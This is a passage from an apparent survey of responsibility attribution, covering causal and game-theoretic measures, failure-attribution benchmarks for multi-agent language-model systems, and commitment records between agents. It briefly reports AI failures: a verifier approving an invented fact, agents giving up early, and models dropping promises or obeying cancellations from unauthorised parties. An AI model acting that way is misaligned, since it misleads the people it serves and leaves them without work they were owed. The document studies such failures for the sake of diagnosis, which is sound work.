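Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose a method for dividing responsibility among the leaders based on the *Shapley value*, a standard tool for sharing a joint result. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins a group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. In the simplest version, the leader who completes a group able to save the king gets all the credit for that order. S then receives 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. S's larger share makes sense because S carries the largest pill and belongs to three of the four smallest groups.

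An organisation can also try to prevent gaps from arising. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when everyone has perfect information, a group decision procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which roughly means that the members' choices end up giving one of them the final say. If the robots' owner wanted one individual to be responsible whenever the gate stayed open, the owner would have to give a single robot the power to close it. Organisations that spread power as a safeguard therefore have to accept some gaps or use a rule for sharing responsibility.

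### Excuses and competing values

The definitions so far look back at an outcome. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, also consider an agent that wants to know in advance what it could become responsible for. LTLf is a logic for statements about finite sequences of events, such as "the card arrives before day 8 ends". They treat everything outside the agent's control as its environment, and distinguish three kinds of responsibility:

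- *Active*: the agent's strategy guaranteed the outcome, which was not inevitable.
- *Passive*: the agent let the outcome happen, although another strategy would have prevented it.
- *Inexcusable passive*: that other strategy was also at least as good as the chosen one at avoiding the outcome, whatever the environment did.

In one example, a robot wants a plant to be watered exactly once in a day. The robot waters the plant in the morning, and it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the overwatering, since the plant would have been fine if the robot had done nothing. But it has an excuse, because without the rain, doing nothing would have left the plant dry.

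De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent risks inexcusable responsibility exactly when the strategy it chooses is not *best-effort*, that is, when another strategy is never worse and sometimes better. A best-effort strategy always exists, so an agent can always avoid this kind of responsibility.

By this test, all three parties in the credit-card case are inexcusably responsible, because working faster never delays a card. The test is too strict because it considers only one outcome. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends the approach to agents with several values, possibly with different priorities. An accuser must name an alternative strategy that would have prevented the harm and that is at least as good across all the agent's values, whatever others do. If rushing the client's card would have delayed other customers' parcels,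 the courier has an excuse. The bank might also have an excuse if it spent the three days checking the client's credit, but not if the request sat unread.

Parker and colleagues also require consistency, meaning that an agent is responsible for a set of failures only if it could have avoided all of them together. If a cleaning robot had only enough time to do one of two tasks, watering the plants or emptying the bins, and did neither, it is responsible for one omission or the other, but not for both. They also show that the safest strategies for an agent choosing in advance are those that no other strategy dominates and that minimise *regret*, which is the gap between the result an agent gets and the best it could have got, given what the others did.

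A trace does not reveal an agent's full strategy, because it records only what the agent did. In the credit-card case, the trace shows that the office printed the card three days after a request on day 4, but not what it would have done with a request on day 1. The office might still have waited until day 7 to print the card. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs every agent's full strategy and leave the problem to future work. De Giacomo and colleagues offer a weaker test, which holds an agent responsible if it would be responsible under at least one strategy of the environment that fits the history.

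The investigator can narrow the possibilities by assuming that the office and the courier would have kept their three-day commitments. On that assumption, a request on day 1 would have produced a card by day 7 at the latest, so the bank's wait made the difference under every strategy that fits the trace.

De Giacomo and colleagues also analyse how hard these questions are to compute. For passive responsibility, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the length of the formula for the outcome, so a computer can solve it with a manageable amount of memory, though possibly not in a manageable time. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the description of the environment, so the time required can grow doubly exponentially with that length. For inexcusable responsibility, the time can grow this way with either length. A detailed description of the other agents could therefore make the calculation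 infeasible.

### Sharing responsibility when chance plays a part

An agent may try to prevent a harm and fail through bad luck. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value to share responsibility in such cases. For each group J of agents, they calculate v(J), the lowest probability of the harm if the members of J act as they did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. With n agents in total, agent i's degree of responsibility is:

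D(i) = Σ [|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] × [v(J with i) − v(J)]

The sum runs over every group J that does not include i. The factor in the first brackets gives each group the weight it has when agents join in random order.

In their example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction. If they brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only the first had braked, 0.2. The degrees of responsibility are:

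- First vehicle: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second vehicle: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Mu and Najib prove that the rule is fair in three respects. The degrees add up to the avoidable part of the risk, here 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Agents that contribute equally have equal degrees, and an agent that contributes nothing has degree 0. An agent's degree can fall when a broader outcome that is still avoidable replaces the original one, although Mu and Najib state that it never does. Suppose two guards each leave a different door unlocked. The first has degree 1 for "the front door is unlocked" but only 1/2 for "a door is unlocked", because the second guard's omission would have been enough on its own.

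A vehicle with worse brakes gets a lower degree of responsibility, because it had less power to prevent the crash. That is reasonable when judging the decision at the junction, but it could reward an owner who neglects maintenance. An investigator would need a history long enough to include the decision not to repair the brakes.

Mu and Najib add responsibility to a logic for probabilistic games and show that checking a formula in the extended logic is in PSPACE, which is within the known bound for the original logic. The rule is simple enough to apply to the credit card by hand, if one treats the timing of each step as its agent's choice.

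| Card due | Measure | Bank | Office | Courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 8 | Mu and Najib's degree | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Day 5 | Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Day 5 | Mu and Najib's degree | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If the card is due on day 5, the Shapley value gives the bank a larger share of responsibility because every combination of changes that would have been fast enough includes an earlier request from the bank. Chockler and Halpern's measure does not reflect this because it counts only the fewest other changes each party would have needed for its own change to make a difference. If the card is due on day 8, the bank scores the same as the others on both measures.

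Both measures also require that the harm occurred. If the bank had waited until day 4 and the office and the courier had happened to work quickly, the card would have arrived on time and neither measure would apply, even though the bank had risked missing the client's deadline. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) provides a logic for such cases that combines probability, time, knowledge and strategic power, and proves that it has an efficient model-checking procedure.

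### What the model must contain

None of these calculations can start from a trace alone. Each needs a model that somebody has built.

| To calculate | The model needs |
|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | The variables, the values each could have taken, the equations, and what actually happened |
| Blame | All of the above for each situation the agent considered possible, with probabilities |
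| Strategic responsibility | The actions open to every agent at each point, their effects, and the situations each agent could not tell apart |
| Responsibility over several values | The agents' strategies, the agent's values and their priorities |
| Shares when chance plays a part | The agents' strategies and the probability of each result of their combined actions |

A trace records little beyond what actually happened. The verdict also depends on claims about what could have happened, and small changes to these claims can alter it. In the credit-card case, suppose that printing and delivery each take at least two days instead of one. Acting alone, the office or the courier could then have brought the arrival forward only to day 9. Each would have needed one other change to meet the deadline of day 8, so each would have degree 1/2. The bank would still have degree 1, now higher than the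 other two, although the trace is the same.

Halpern regards this dependence on the model as an advantage, because it focuses a dispute on which model describes the world better. Here, the dispute would be about whether the office could have printed a card in one day. The office's records of other jobs could help settle it, but the three entries in the trace could not.

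## Failure attribution in systems of language-model agents

Few developers have time to build a causal model of every failed run, and researchers who study language-model agents usually do without one. Instead, they ask a person or another language model to read the trace and identify the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made its decisive mistake. They call this task failure attribution. Unlike Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, which sorts failures by type, failure attribution always ends with a named agent.

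Failure attribution is meant to help developers repair the system. A developer who learns that the web-browsing agent went wrong at step 12 knows which prompt or tool to examine first. Researchers call that agent "failure-responsible", a label that readers can easily mistake for a finding about duty or blame.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the task of failure attribution and built the first benchmark for it, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the specific question, and these runs last at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Some of those runs last 130 steps.

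The definition of a decisive error is a counterfactual test. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and adjust the later actions to fit. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest one counts. Which mistakes pass depends on how the later actions change after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust these actions "to ensure correctness", which could mean that every agent performs well from then on. On that reading, correcting almost any early mistake would save the run, including one that a later agent should have caught.

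Three experts applied the test by reading the logs and judging what would have happened, without rerunning the systems. This took them 84 hours. Each labelled a third of the runs and marked the labels they were unsure of, between 15% and 30% of the total. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion and then checked one another's work. Their written guideline differed from the formal definition. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the agent with the most serious one, even if it wasn't the earliest. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose one. The guideline also allowed for "some subjectivity".

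Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, do the experts' job. In the first, it read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated the process on that half, and so on. The table averages GPT-4o's scores with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

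| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, CaptainAgent | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Across both parts, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Reading the whole log helped the model identify the agent, presumably because it could compare what all the agents did, but made the exact step harder to find. On the short runs, no method found the step much more often than a random guess. Over all the Magentic-One runs taken together, however, each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake, which may be enough for a developer deciding what to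 repair.

### The point at which failure becomes inevitable

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive step differently. It is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run fails:

t* = the smallest t such that all feasible continuations after step t fail

Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 5, and a verifier whose job is to catch invented facts approves it at step 7. The research agent is responsible under the Who&When definition, because correcting step 5 would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier approved the fact.

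The formula alone does not single out the verifier. Some later agent might happen to notice the invention, so failure may not be strictly inevitable until the last step. Chen and colleagues select the verifier by adding a principle about roles. An earlier mistake stays recoverable, they hold, as long as a later agent is "explicitly responsible for checking and correcting it", and stops being recoverable when that agent fails to do so. The label therefore depends on a forward-looking responsibility, which an annotator has to find in the agents' prompts or the system's design.

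Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, but the benchmark treats its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. Who&When's logs contain only the agents' outputs, while TraceElephant also records each agent's inputs and configuration and the system's architecture, and includes a working copy of the system for reruns. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone.

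They gave GPT-4o the correct answer to the task and tools for searching the trace, then withheld parts of the record to measure the effect of the extra information.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and reruns | 67% | 33% |

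Full traces nearly doubled the accuracy of identifying the decisive step. Without seeing an agent's inputs, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent reasoned badly or never received the information it needed. Even with full traces, early mistakes were hard to find. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 52% when the decisive step fell in the last third of the run but 8% when it fell in the first third, probably because a bad plan may do no visible damage until much later.

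### Both definitions applied to the late card

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the credit card. Suppose printing and delivery can each take one to three days, as in the causal model of the case.

Under the Who&When definition, the bank is responsible. If it had passed on the request on day 1, the card would have arrived on day 7, and nobody made an earlier mistake. But the bank's mistake was to wait, and the trace has no entry for waiting, so an annotator would probably mark the confirmation on day 4 instead.

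The other definition, read as a formula, makes the courier responsible. The card could still have arrived by day 6 when the bank confirmed the request on day 4, and by day 8 when the office handed it over on day 7. Failure became inevitable only when the courier chose a slower delivery. Yet the courier did not miss its own deadline, which was day 10.

This verdict also changes with assumptions that the trace cannot confirm:

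| Fastest possible printing and delivery | When failure becomes inevitable | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three days each | Day 2 ends without a confirmation | Bank |
| Two days each | Day 6 ends without a printed card | Office |
| One day each | The courier chooses a slower delivery on day 7 | Courier |

The courier would not be at fault under the principle about roles, since nobody had made it responsible for getting a late card back on schedule. But the principle does not clearly identify who is at fault, because no role included a duty to check progress. The bank is the closest candidate, because only the bank owed the client a card by day 8.

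The Who&When definition selects the bank because the bank acted first, not because the definition tracks duties better. Suppose the bank had confirmed on day 2, the office had printed on day 5, and the courier had taken four days, one more than its commitment allowed. The card would have arrived on day 9. If the bank had confirmed on day 1, the card would have arrived on day 8, so the test, applied mechanically, still selects the bank, although the bank had left the others all the time they were entitled to. To avoid this result, an annotator has to decide that confirming on day 2 was not a mistake, which requires knowing the three commitments.

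A label such as "courier, day 7" has the same defect, because it could apply whether the courier broke its promise or kept it. A developer who saw only the label might replace a reliable courier. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also ignores the commitments, but it doesn't single out the courier, because it is 1 for all three parties.

### What a model encodes and what it answers

GPT-4o's low scores might mean that language models cannot recognise the decisive step, or that they recognise it but answer badly. To find out which, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, examined the internals of seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

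As a model processes a log, it represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Zheng and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to recognise the steps that the Who&When experts had labelled as decisive. For a new log, the probe scores every step and selects the one with the highest score. It found the right step much more often than the models did in their written answers, a difference the researchers call the "knows-but-won't-say gap".

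They then tried to close the gap with a method called *grafting*, which works on attention heads, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier text:

1. On labelled logs, find the *locator heads*, which direct most of their attention to the decisive step.
2. Find the *writer heads*, which contribute most to the step number that the model gives as its answer.
3. On a new log, let the locator heads vote for a step.
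4. Add a signal for that step's number to the writer heads, so that the model becomes more likely to state it.

The last two stages need no label for the new log. The table gives the range of step accuracy across the seven models. The first row uses the best of three prompting methods for each model.

| Method | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |
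| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |

Grafting found the right step more often than the best prompt did, for every model and on both parts of the benchmark. Prompting was sometimes better at naming the agent.

The results show that activations contain information about the labels, but not that the model represents which agent caused the failure. A probe trained on the experts' labels may learn their labelling habits, such as a preference for certain kinds of step. Zheng and colleagues did not compare the probes with a classifier given only the position or wording of each step, which would have helped to rule this out. The percentages also imply test sets of only 63 runs and, for Magentic-One, 28, so a single Magentic-One run accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

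The gap may matter less in stronger models. Zheng and colleagues also prompted five recent commercial models, and the best of them found more of the decisive steps than any probe did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% in the CaptainAgent runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% in the Magentic-One runs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One runs. Zheng and colleagues call the commercial models' lead on the longer Magentic-One runs modest, but those models found 25% to 39% of the decisive steps, and none of the small models found more than 11% with the same kind of prompt.

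### What a high score measures

These figures are far above those of 2025, and specialised methods have also improved. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, reports that modelling how an error spreads gives better step accuracy than the methods it was compared with on both parts of Who&When. But a reader can sometimes score well without working out what went wrong.

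One shortcut is to name the last step every time. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that this rule was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. They built a set of failures by customer-service agents, and in most of them the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach. No step in such a run makes failure unavoidable, so the label marks where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. Several published methods still clearly beat that rule, though not on the failures where an agent gave up.

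Another way to get more reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. The label is the inserted error, so it does not depend on an expert's judgment.

Inserted errors can leave other clues, however. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text-based game. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that named the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on the labels scored at least as well, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Three general models without this training scored only 56% to 59%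 on the original runs, but those tested with the added reasoning lost at most 9 points. The general models would serve a developer better, because agents keep writing out their reasoning after real mistakes.

### Replaying the run with a correction

Developers can sometimes carry out the experiment described in the definition of a decisive error by restoring the system to the moment before the suspected step, correcting that step, and letting the run continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about why an agent failed should rest on this kind of evidence, because a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it.

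TraceElephant uses a limited form of rerun. The method proposes up to three suspected steps, changes the input at the suspected step to steer the agent away from the error, and checks the next three steps. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Because the rerun stops early, it shows whether the agent's behaviour improves but not whether the task would have succeeded.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a run as a structural causal model. It has the agent redo one step, continues the run from there many times, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Where steps interact, it uses the Shapley value to divide credit among them, as Mu and Najib do for agents. So far it has been validated only on artificial cases with known answers.

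Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, go further and score a diagnosis entirely by its effect. Their environment simulates the back office of an online shop, where a single agent handles refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from that point five times. It also continues five times from the same point after repeating its own original action, as a placebo. The score is:

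causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo

The placebo is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. When Canale and Soulis simply restarted runs at random steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 recent models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, at 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often each chose the step that most of the others chose, which resembles scoring against a label. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43, so a model's agreement with the others about where a run went wrong is a poor guide to whether it can repair the failure.

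In one of the failures, which involved compensation for late deliveries, the agent sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one under the placebo. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, after which it succeeded three times, compared with none under the placebo. Both corrections repaired the run, but a benchmark with a single label per failure would have marked at least one of them wrong.

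A replay would not settle who was at fault for the late credit card either. Replacing the courier's delivery with a one-day delivery would bring the card on day 8, so that correction would receive the full score. An earlier request by the bank would also receive it. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective correction need not address the earliest cause. It also need not address a broken commitment.

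Restoring a run exactly can be difficult even in a simulation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then compared the restored copies with the original runs. The saved files were identical, yet the continuations diverged in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20%. The copies agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The files omitted the current position in the random-number sequence that determined when tools failed, and adding it removed every divergence. The task's final result was the same in every case, and a fixed program replaced the language model, so it is unclear how often such errors would change a verdict about a real agent.

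### Disagreement and failures with several causes

Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently read 289 logs and mark every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

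Chen and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on their first, independent labels. The difference might be because they had to choose one step per run, had fuller traces, or used a definition that refers to roles.

In and colleagues conclude that the poor results on Who&When came from its assumption of a single right answer rather than from weakness in the models. They asked models to analyse each log several times and ranked the steps by how often a model chose them. These rankings matched the experts' far better than random ones did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. This supports the view that a single label marks some reasonable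 answers wrong, but it does not show that the models were already good at the task, because the study used newer models and a more forgiving measure, and 0.44 is still far from a perfect match.

Attribution can be ambiguous even when a failure is caused deliberately. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer, even though each contains an inserted error.

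Other failures have several causes. If either of two agents' mistakes would have been enough to spoil the result, a replay that corrects only one of them still fails. Testing the mistakes one at a time therefore clears both agents, as the simple counterfactual test clears Suzy and Billy. A replay would have to correct both mistakes at once to avoid the failure.

Such cases may be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, back to the earliest fault whose effects reached the final result. They recorded a second, independent fault in 34 runs. In the Who&When runs, the earliest fault was at the labelled step in 40 cases, before it in 37 and after it in 11. When it came earlier, the original plan or list of facts usually contained a false assumption, which an agent then acted on at the labelled step. A language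 model made these judgements. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 later cases by hand but left a wider human check to future work, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Wang and colleagues also found that many failures in Who&When involved something other than an agent. A text search, which did not rely on the language model's judgement, showed that the model provider's content filter had blocked the orchestrator and ended 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of them, the software that ran the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed the orchestrator for four of these 25 failures and other agents, mostly the web-browsing agent, for 21. Those agents may well have made mistakes before the filter ended the run, but the experts had to name an agent, so they could not name the filter or the software that supplied the answer.

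## Explicit commitments among language-model agents

The annotators of Who&When had to infer from the agents' messages what each agent owed the others. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of language-model agents that record these obligations as they work, with no central agent directing them. An agent that needs help, the *delegator*, asks another agent, the *delegatee*, for a particular outcome, and the request opens a commitment record.

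The record contains:

- an identifier and a version number
- the delegator, the delegatee and the requested outcome
- the terms, including the condition that makes the work due, the test for completion, permissions, budget and timing
- the commitment's current state
- the duties that each agent has in that state

In the vocabulary of social commitments, the delegatee is the debtor, the delegator is the creditor, and the condition that makes the work due is the antecedent. A record can be in one of nine states.

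| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Requested | The delegator has asked, and the delegatee owes nothing yet |
| Agreed | The delegatee has accepted the current version |
| Detached | The antecedent has come true |
| Executing | The delegatee has reported starting work |
| Discharged | The delegator has verified the result |
| Violated | The delegator has verified that a due result is missing, or that the delegatee broke an agreed limit |
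| Cancelled | The delegator ended the commitment before verifying a result |
| Released | The delegator freed the delegatee without recording a violation |
| Expired | Time ran out with the matter unresolved |

Agents use a fixed set of messages to propose, accept or decline a delegation, ask questions, report progress or problems, submit a result with evidence, and propose new terms. New terms take effect only when both agents agree to them. The delegator changes the delegation's state after checking the evidence; reports and questions do not change it by themselves. Software rules block actions that the state does not allow, such as starting work on a request the delegatee has not accepted.

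A delegatee can subcontract part of its work by opening a new record, in which it is the delegator. A link between the two records shows that one commitment supports the other.

### How the records differ from Singh's commitments

In the new mechanism, the delegator must monitor the work from its request until the commitment ends, and must step in if something threatens the result, for example by replacing a delegatee that has failed. The creditor in Singh's account, by contrast, has no duties under a commitment.

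Such a duty might not have saved the bank's promise in the credit-card case. On day 7 the courier was on course to deliver within its three days, so nothing threatened the result the bank had requested. The bank would have seen from the link between the records that its promise to the client depended on the courier, but it would still have had to compare the two deadlines, as Comodo does. The mechanism would also have made the client responsible for monitoring the bank. That may suit a team with a shared goal, but few customers would accept it.

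The creditor also has more power than in Singh's account, where the delivery itself discharges the courier's commitment. Here the delegator must first verify the delivery, so it could record a discharge based on false evidence or withhold one that the delegatee has earned. Because the mechanism has no context group to hear a complaint, an investigator should treat the recorded state as the delegator's opinion.

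In Singh's model, a debtor can cancel a commitment and answer for it afterwards. A delegatee that wants to withdraw can only report a problem or propose new terms, because only the delegator can decide on "cancelled" or "released".

After a missed deadline, a commitment is violated if the delegator verifies that the result is missing, but it expires if nobody resolves the matter in time. Under the life cycle of Telang and colleagues, it would be violated in both cases. An investigator looking for broken commitments therefore has to check the expired ones too.

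### Tests on shared tasks

Nguyen and colleagues tested the mechanism mainly on the benchmark from *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 300 tasks, many of which require an agent to operate several online services. Completion counts for 80% of a task's score and recovery from injected tool errors for 20%, but breaking a safety rule can reduce the score to zero. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tools at random among sixteen agents so that no agent could finish a task alone.

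With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the mechanism scored 72.8. AgentVerse, which assigns roles to its agents, was the best of ten rival systems and scored 66.5. The lead was larger with the small model Qwen3-4B, where the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. The researchers then removed or changed one part of the mechanism at a time.

| System, with GPT-5.4 | Task score | "Responsibility score" |
|---|---|---|
| Full mechanism | 72.8 | 82.8 |
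| AgentVerse | 66.5 | 72.6 |
| Task goes first to the most relevant agent only | 61.5 | 73.9 |
| No links between supporting commitments | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| No explicit duties for the delegator | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No commitment life cycle | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| No explicit duties for the delegatee | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| No message protocol | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Removing the life cycle lowered the task score by 16.2 points and the responsibility score by 35.0, so this system clearly depends on its records. The records may not explain its lead over other systems, though, because the full mechanism also gives each new task to all sixteen agents at once, which has little to do with commitments. When only the most relevant agent received the task, the system scored lower than AgentVerse.

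The tests also do not show that a team is better than one agent. Ye and colleagues gave a single GPT-5.4 agent all the tools, and it scored 78.4 on the tasks without images or video. The comparison is not fair, because the single agent faced no injected errors and none of the harder visual tasks. But the mechanism helped the team cope with a division of tools that the experimenters had imposed.

### What the responsibility score measures

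The responsibility score is the average of four percentages. Three concern *environmental failures*, which are explicit signs of trouble from a tool or its surroundings, such as a timeout or an item marked "out of stock".

| Part | What it measures | Mechanism | AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate | Share of failures that some agent reported | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Monitor | Share of failures after which an agent changed its actions | 99.0 | 95.7 |
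| Intervene | Share of those changes that solved or avoided the problem | 67.0 | 40.6 |
| Fulfilment | Average completion of the tasks | 65.4 | 58.4 |

The mechanism's advantage is mostly in recovery, since AgentVerse's agents noticed and reported nearly as many errors. Each system's percentages are also based on the failures its own agents ran into, so two systems may have faced different problems.

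None of the four parts measures whether anyone identified the right culprit. An agent gets credit for reporting an error no matter who had the duty to prevent it, and loses no points for a false accusation. The score also misses failures that produce no error message. In the credit-card case, the request waited for three days, so the first three parts would have had nothing to count.

Nguyen and colleagues report that systems with higher responsibility scores did better on the tasks. Some of that correlation arises because task completion makes up a quarter of the responsibility score and most of the task score.

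### The attribution result

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the mechanism's monitoring method assigns blame, by using it to diagnose the failed runs in Who&When. They followed the scoring in *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which requires a system to name the agent at fault and classify the error as one of Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure modes, but not to find the decisive step. Results are reported as F1 scores, which balance wrong answers against missed ones.

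| System | Agent | Type of error | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism with GPT-5.4 | 66.30 | 23.91 | 14.67 | 34.96 |
| o3 | 53.10 | 14.88 | 7.41 | 25.13 |
| Mechanism with Qwen3-4B | 54.89 | 10.87 | 7.07 | 24.28 |
| Qwen3-8B in thinking mode | 37.91 | 4.65 | 1.95 | 14.84 |

Nguyen and colleagues did not report how GPT-5.4 performs alone, so the lead of almost ten points over o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, may come from GPT-5.4 rather than from the mechanism. With Qwen3-4B, the mechanism scored slightly below o3 but above the larger Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the mechanism helps, although the two Qwen models differ in more than size.

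The number of agents each system named may also have affected the scores. The scoring allows a system to name several agents, but each Who&When run has only one correct agent, so every extra name lowers the score. The mechanism's figures all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 184, as they would if it named exactly one agent per run, but o3's figures do not.

ATBench-C, which tests whether a system can recognise harmful runs, provides a better-controlled comparison. Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of 25.5 alone and 73.8 with the monitoring method, and the share of harmful runs it caught rose from 15% to 82%. Another team had measured the model alone, so the conditions may have differed, but the gap is large enough that the method probably helps a small model recognise harmful runs, which is easier than working out who caused the harm.

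Neither test shows whether commitment records help an investigator. The Who&When runs came from systems that kept no such records, so the monitor used ordinary logs. A direct test would use failed runs of the mechanism itself and compare investigators who could see the records with those who could not.

### Who may release a promise

A record of a commitment is useful only if it shows the correct state, which can change when somebody calls the commitment off. Wei and colleagues used a simulated office chat to test whether language models respect Singh's rule that only the creditor or the context group may release a debtor from a commitment.

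In a typical episode, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Someone then tries to cancel the request. The attempt may come from Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or software. It may be an outright cancellation, a hint that the room isn't needed, or a claim that Alice no longer wants it. Later, the agenda becomes final. The assistant should drop the promise if Alice or her chosen colleague cancelled it, and check with Alice if it hears of a cancellation second-hand.

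The researchers varied the speaker, the wording, the delay and the type of promise to make 1,440 episodes, and reported results on 1,080 of them. In half of the episodes, the assistant's instructions included a policy on who may cancel a request. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model made each mistake.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Let the wrong party release it: no policy | With policy | Acted despite a valid release: no policy | With policy |
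|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 61 | 56 | 32 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8 | 18 | 13 | 67 | 62 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 19 | 5 | 53 | 43 |
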